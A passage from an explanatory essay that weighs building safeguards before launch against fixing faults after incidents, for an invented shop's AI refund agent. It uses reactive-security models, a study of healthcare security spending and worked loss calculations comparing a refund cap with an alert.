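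The records also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies showed the cost of fixes rising steeply well before that point, so the rise should have appeared in their data too. That is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but it doesn't settle what happens after release. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that a fix after release on a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as an early one, but neither company published the figures behind these ratios.

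Neither side studied AI agents, and both measured the work of repairing a fault rather than the harm it does before it is repaired. Suppose an engineer at the invented shop needs four hours to build the refund agent's hourly cap, whether before launch or after. Waiting adds no labour, but if the shop builds the cap only after a fault has run for eight hours, it has already lost the $12,000 given by the loss formula when half the money is recovered. Delay can therefore be expensive for an agent that can pay people, even if Menzies and colleagues are right.

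Repair effort may also follow a different pattern with agents. An engineer can correct a sentence in the agent's instructions in a minute at any stage, whereas the shop can't repair a fault inside a rented model at all. Neither dataset includes cases like these.

### Two arguments for waiting

If a late repair takes little extra work, a team might save effort by waiting to see which faults occur and fixing only those. Two mathematical models give reasons to think this can be rational.

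*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) describes a system as a network of states connected by steps. One state might be "the attacker controls the web server", and a step might lead from there to the customer database. An attack is a path through these states, and the attacker gains something of value at each one.

The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the steps. Spending on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker but never blocks it completely. If the defender spends *d* on a step, and *w* measures how hard that step is to defend, the attacker pays *d/w* to take it. In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and picks a path, and the defender then learns which path the attacker picked.

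Barth and colleagues compare two defenders. The planner knows the whole network in advance but must divide the budget once and keep that division. The learner starts with no knowledge of the network and discovers a step in an attack only when an attacker takes it. After each attack, the learner moves money towards the steps that attackers have used, giving more to those that are easy to defend. The learner considers all past attacks, because a defender who responds only to the latest one will always be defending against the previous attack.

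Over many rounds, the learner does almost as well as the best possible planner. On average, the attacker's profit per attack is higher against the learner by at most

*B × √(ln E ÷ 2T) + B × (ln E + m) ÷ T*

where *B* is the budget, *E* the number of steps in the network, *T* the number of attacks so far and *m* the average of 1/*w*. With ten steps that each have a *w* of 1, the maximum difference is 67% of the budget after 10 attacks, 14% after 100 and 4% after 1,000.

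The learner can even do better than the planner if the planner has to guess what attackers want. Suppose 20 databases are equally hard to defend, and only one contains anything worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which one has to spread the money over all 20, while the learner soon sees which one attackers target and stops paying to protect the rest.

The result holds only if no single attack can be catastrophic, the defender can move the budget around without losing any of it, and the defender can see the attacks.

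The iterated weakest link model gives a different reason to wait. In each round, the defender decides which threats to protect against, and the attacker exploits the cheapest one left unprotected. Only the attacker knows what each attack would cost, so the defender may spend money protecting against attacks that nobody would have tried.

Suppose the invented shop has five possible weaknesses and can close each for $1,000. It doesn't know which one thieves would find easiest, and each attack would cost it $2,000. Closing all five costs $5,000. Waiting for an attack and then closing the weakness behind it costs $3,000 if the thieves find the other four too much trouble. If they move on to a second weakness, waiting costs $6,000, and closing all five at the start would have been cheaper. Thieves moved on in this way after UK banks introduced chip-based checks in shops and at cash machines. Criminals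 used cloned British cards at foreign machines that lacked the checks, and fraud without a physical card rose far more than forecast.

Waiting is attractive here because the shop doesn't know which point is weakest. If it did, it could close that point for $1,000 and avoid the attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to work done before release, and treats that work as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty as well as raise the attacker's costs. An afternoon of threat modelling that identified the weakest of the five points would be worth $2,000 to the shop, the difference between the cost of waiting and the cost of closing that point in advance.

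### Where waiting fails

Barth and colleagues concede that a reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. In the example of the five weaknesses, if one attack costs $12,000 instead of $2,000, waiting costs at least $13,000, while closing all five still costs $5,000. A loss the shop can survive may also be ruinous for a customer, for instance if the refund agent sends the customer's new address to a violent former partner.

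Changes in the agent's behaviour also weaken the case for waiting. Barth and colleagues' guarantee holds for any series of attacks, so it still applies when the agent changes, but it only promises that the learner will come close to the best fixed plan. If the agent behaves differently every few months, no fixed plan may be any good. The learner also needs many rounds. If the shop has one incident a month and its model's developer releases a new version every three months, the shop sees three incidents before some of what it has learned goes out of date. In the weakest link model, a new version may also open an easier route than the one the shop has just closed.

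Both models were also built around attackers. A thief may try another shop if stealing from one becomes harder, but an agent that has misread the returns policy will keep misreading it regardless of how hard theft is.

A defender can't learn from an incident while nobody notices it, as happened with the false police tip. Barth and colleagues advise companies that want to rely on reaction to buy monitoring tools and build a testing lab in advance, so that they can install a fix quickly. A simulation study, *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, found that companies which pay for incident response only once incidents have become frequent, severe or expensive enough get it late. They can also fall into a loop that keeps managers unaware of the risks. The invented shop could easily fall into this loop, because without its morning check it would see few wrong refunds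 and so have little reason to pay someone to look for them.

### Evidence from hospitals

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared the security spending and breaches of 2,386 US healthcare organisations, using data that Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* dates to 2005–2009. They counted an investment as proactive if the organisation made it before a breach and as reactive if it followed one. The investments were security products such as firewalls, encryption, antivirus software and intrusion detection.

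Proactive spending was associated with fewer breaches and, according to Temple University, with smaller breaches that cost less to report. In a version of the analysis that measured spending in dollars, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate. For reactive spending, the rate was 0.2% lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson presents the study as a response to researchers who advise organisations to watch attacks first and then decide where to spend. He thinks they overlook how much an organisation learns by searching for its own weaknesses. He also points out that patients suffer the real harm of a breach, through lost privacy and lasting fear of fraud.

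The study is the best evidence here from real organisations, but it doesn't prove that early spending caused the difference. Hospitals weren't randomly assigned to spend early or late, and a well-run hospital may both buy protection early and have fewer breaches for other reasons. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this statistically, but only to the extent that their correction captures what made the hospitals different. The dollar amounts are estimates based on typical prices and the size of each organisation. The difference between the two effects is also less certain than the percentages suggest. It is about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of two, according to a rough calculation from the published figures that treats the two estimates as independent.

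Proactive spending also seemed to do much less where a law required it. The 4% reduction shrank to about 1%, perhaps because organisations then buy whatever satisfies the law without looking for their own weak points. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied US healthcare, argue that some organisations adopt security measures more for show than for use, and that this affects how much they benefit. An hour of threat modelling may be worth less when it is done for an auditor than when engineers intend to use the result.

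Kwon and Johnson's study only partly supports putting design first, because it compared early spending with late spending, not prevention with response. It counted intrusion detection as proactive if a hospital bought it before its first breach, and by the same logic a runbook that a team writes before launch would also count. The study is evidence against waiting for the first incident, but it doesn't show whether the early hours should go into limits or alarms.

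### The refund agent's next hour

The invented shop can make that choice by estimating how much each measure would save. With no measures in place, the fault that causes 60 wrong refunds an hour results in a lasting loss of $12,000 per incident.

The $500 hourly cap reduces the payments over eight hours from $24,000 to at most $4,000. The shop recovers half, so it loses $2,000.

The alternative is an alert from a separate program that compares refunds with the warehouse's record of returned parcels, so it works with or without the cap. When it fires, someone stops the agent within ten minutes. By then the agent has paid ten wrong refunds worth $500, of which the shop never recovers $250. But the alert fires in only 70% of incidents, and in the other 30% the fault runs for the full eight hours. The average loss is therefore 0.7 × $250 + 0.3 × $12,000, or $3,775.

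If the shop has both the cap and the alert, the cap limits the loss whenever the alert fails. The average loss is then 0.7 × $250 + 0.3 × $2,000, or $775.

| Measures in place | Average lasting loss per incident | Saving if the shop adds this measure first | Saving if it adds this measure second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $12,000 | | |
| Hourly cap | $2,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Alert | $3,775 | $8,225 | $1,225 |
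| Both | $775 | | |

Each measure is worth much less once the other exists, because both prevent some of the same losses. With a working alert, the cap matters only in the 30% of incidents that the alert misses, so its value falls from $10,000 to $3,000. With the cap in place, the alert can reduce a loss of only $2,000 instead of $12,000. Adding the savings from each measure used alone would give $18,225, which is more than the shop could lose.

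To decide how to use its hours, the shop should also divide each saving by the hours of work it takes. If the cap takes four hours to build and test, it saves $2,500 per incident for each hour of work. An alert that takes five hours saves $1,645 per incident for each hour of work if built first, but only $245 if built after the cap. The alert may still be worth building then, but neither measure stops the agent from leaking an address, so after building the cap the shop might do better to spend its next hour on the lookup tool or the agent's memory.

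The order changes if the payment company doesn't offer a cap and an engineer needs 20 hours to build one. The cap then saves only $500 per hour of work, so the alert should come first.

An alert that fires in more than about 85% of incidents leaves a lower average loss on its own than the cap does on its own. At 95%, the alert alone leaves an average loss of $837.50, and adding the cap afterwards saves only another $500.

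However, a small company also needs to consider how large a single loss could be. With the cap, no incident of this kind costs more than $2,000. With a 95% alert and no cap, one incident in 20 still costs $12,000, and over ten incidents there is about a 40% chance of at least one such loss. If losing $12,000 would close the company, it should build the cap first, even though the alert has the better average. Comparing averages overlooks this risk, a weakness Barth and colleagues also admit in their own model.

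The cap can delay honest customers' refunds every week, while the alert costs little when nothing is wrong, apart from false alarms. Suppose staff spend $40 worth of time a week releasing those refunds, or $2,080 a year. With one incident a year, the cap's net saving falls to $7,920, slightly below the alert's $8,225, so the alert should come first. The cap is still worth adding afterwards, since it saves a further $3,000 a year. If incidents happen only every other year, the cap costs $4,160 for each incident, which is more than the $3,000 it saves once the alert exists. It then no longer pays for itself, at least for a shop that could survive an occasional $12,000 loss.

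All these figures assume that the cap still works when the alert fails. The near miss with the dining set showed that one wrong assumption can defeat two safeguards at once. If a shared fault disables both the cap and the alert in one incident out of ten, and the alert still fires in 70% of incidents, the average loss with both in place rises from $775 to $1,775. An hour spent checking that the cap and the alert don't depend on the same server, login or order records could therefore prevent more loss than an hour spent making the alert slightly faster.

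### Replacing the invented numbers

Every number in this comparison is invented, but the shop could replace most of them with its own records.

| Invented number | Data that would replace it |
|---|---|
| One incident a year | Incidents and near misses per 1,000 requests, counted separately for each kind of failure |
| 60 wrong refunds an hour at $50 each | Payment records from past incidents, or from faults that testers introduce into a copy of the system |
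| Eight hours before anyone stops the agent | The time from the first wrong refund to the last, including incidents that start at night |
| Half the money recovered | The payment company's record of reversed refunds |
| The alert fires in 70% of incidents | The share of introduced faults that set it off, and any real incidents that it missed |
| $40 a week to release honest refunds | The number of honest refunds held, the time staff spend on them and the customers who complain or leave |
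| Four hours for the cap and five for the alert | Time sheets, including later maintenance |

Some of this data exists before launch. The shop already pays refunds by hand, so an engineer can apply the proposed cap to last year's records and count the legitimate refunds it would have held. If they all fall in the week after a holiday, the shop could raise the cap for that week and remove most of the $2,080 cost.

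The alert's reliability is harder to measure. If testers introduce ten faults and the alert catches seven, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, a range that includes the 85% at which the order changes. If it catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%, which is all below 85%, so the cap comes first on these figures. Software can introduce 100 faults into a test copy in an afternoon, but only faults that someone at the shop has already thought of, and the alert may catch a smaller share of the others.
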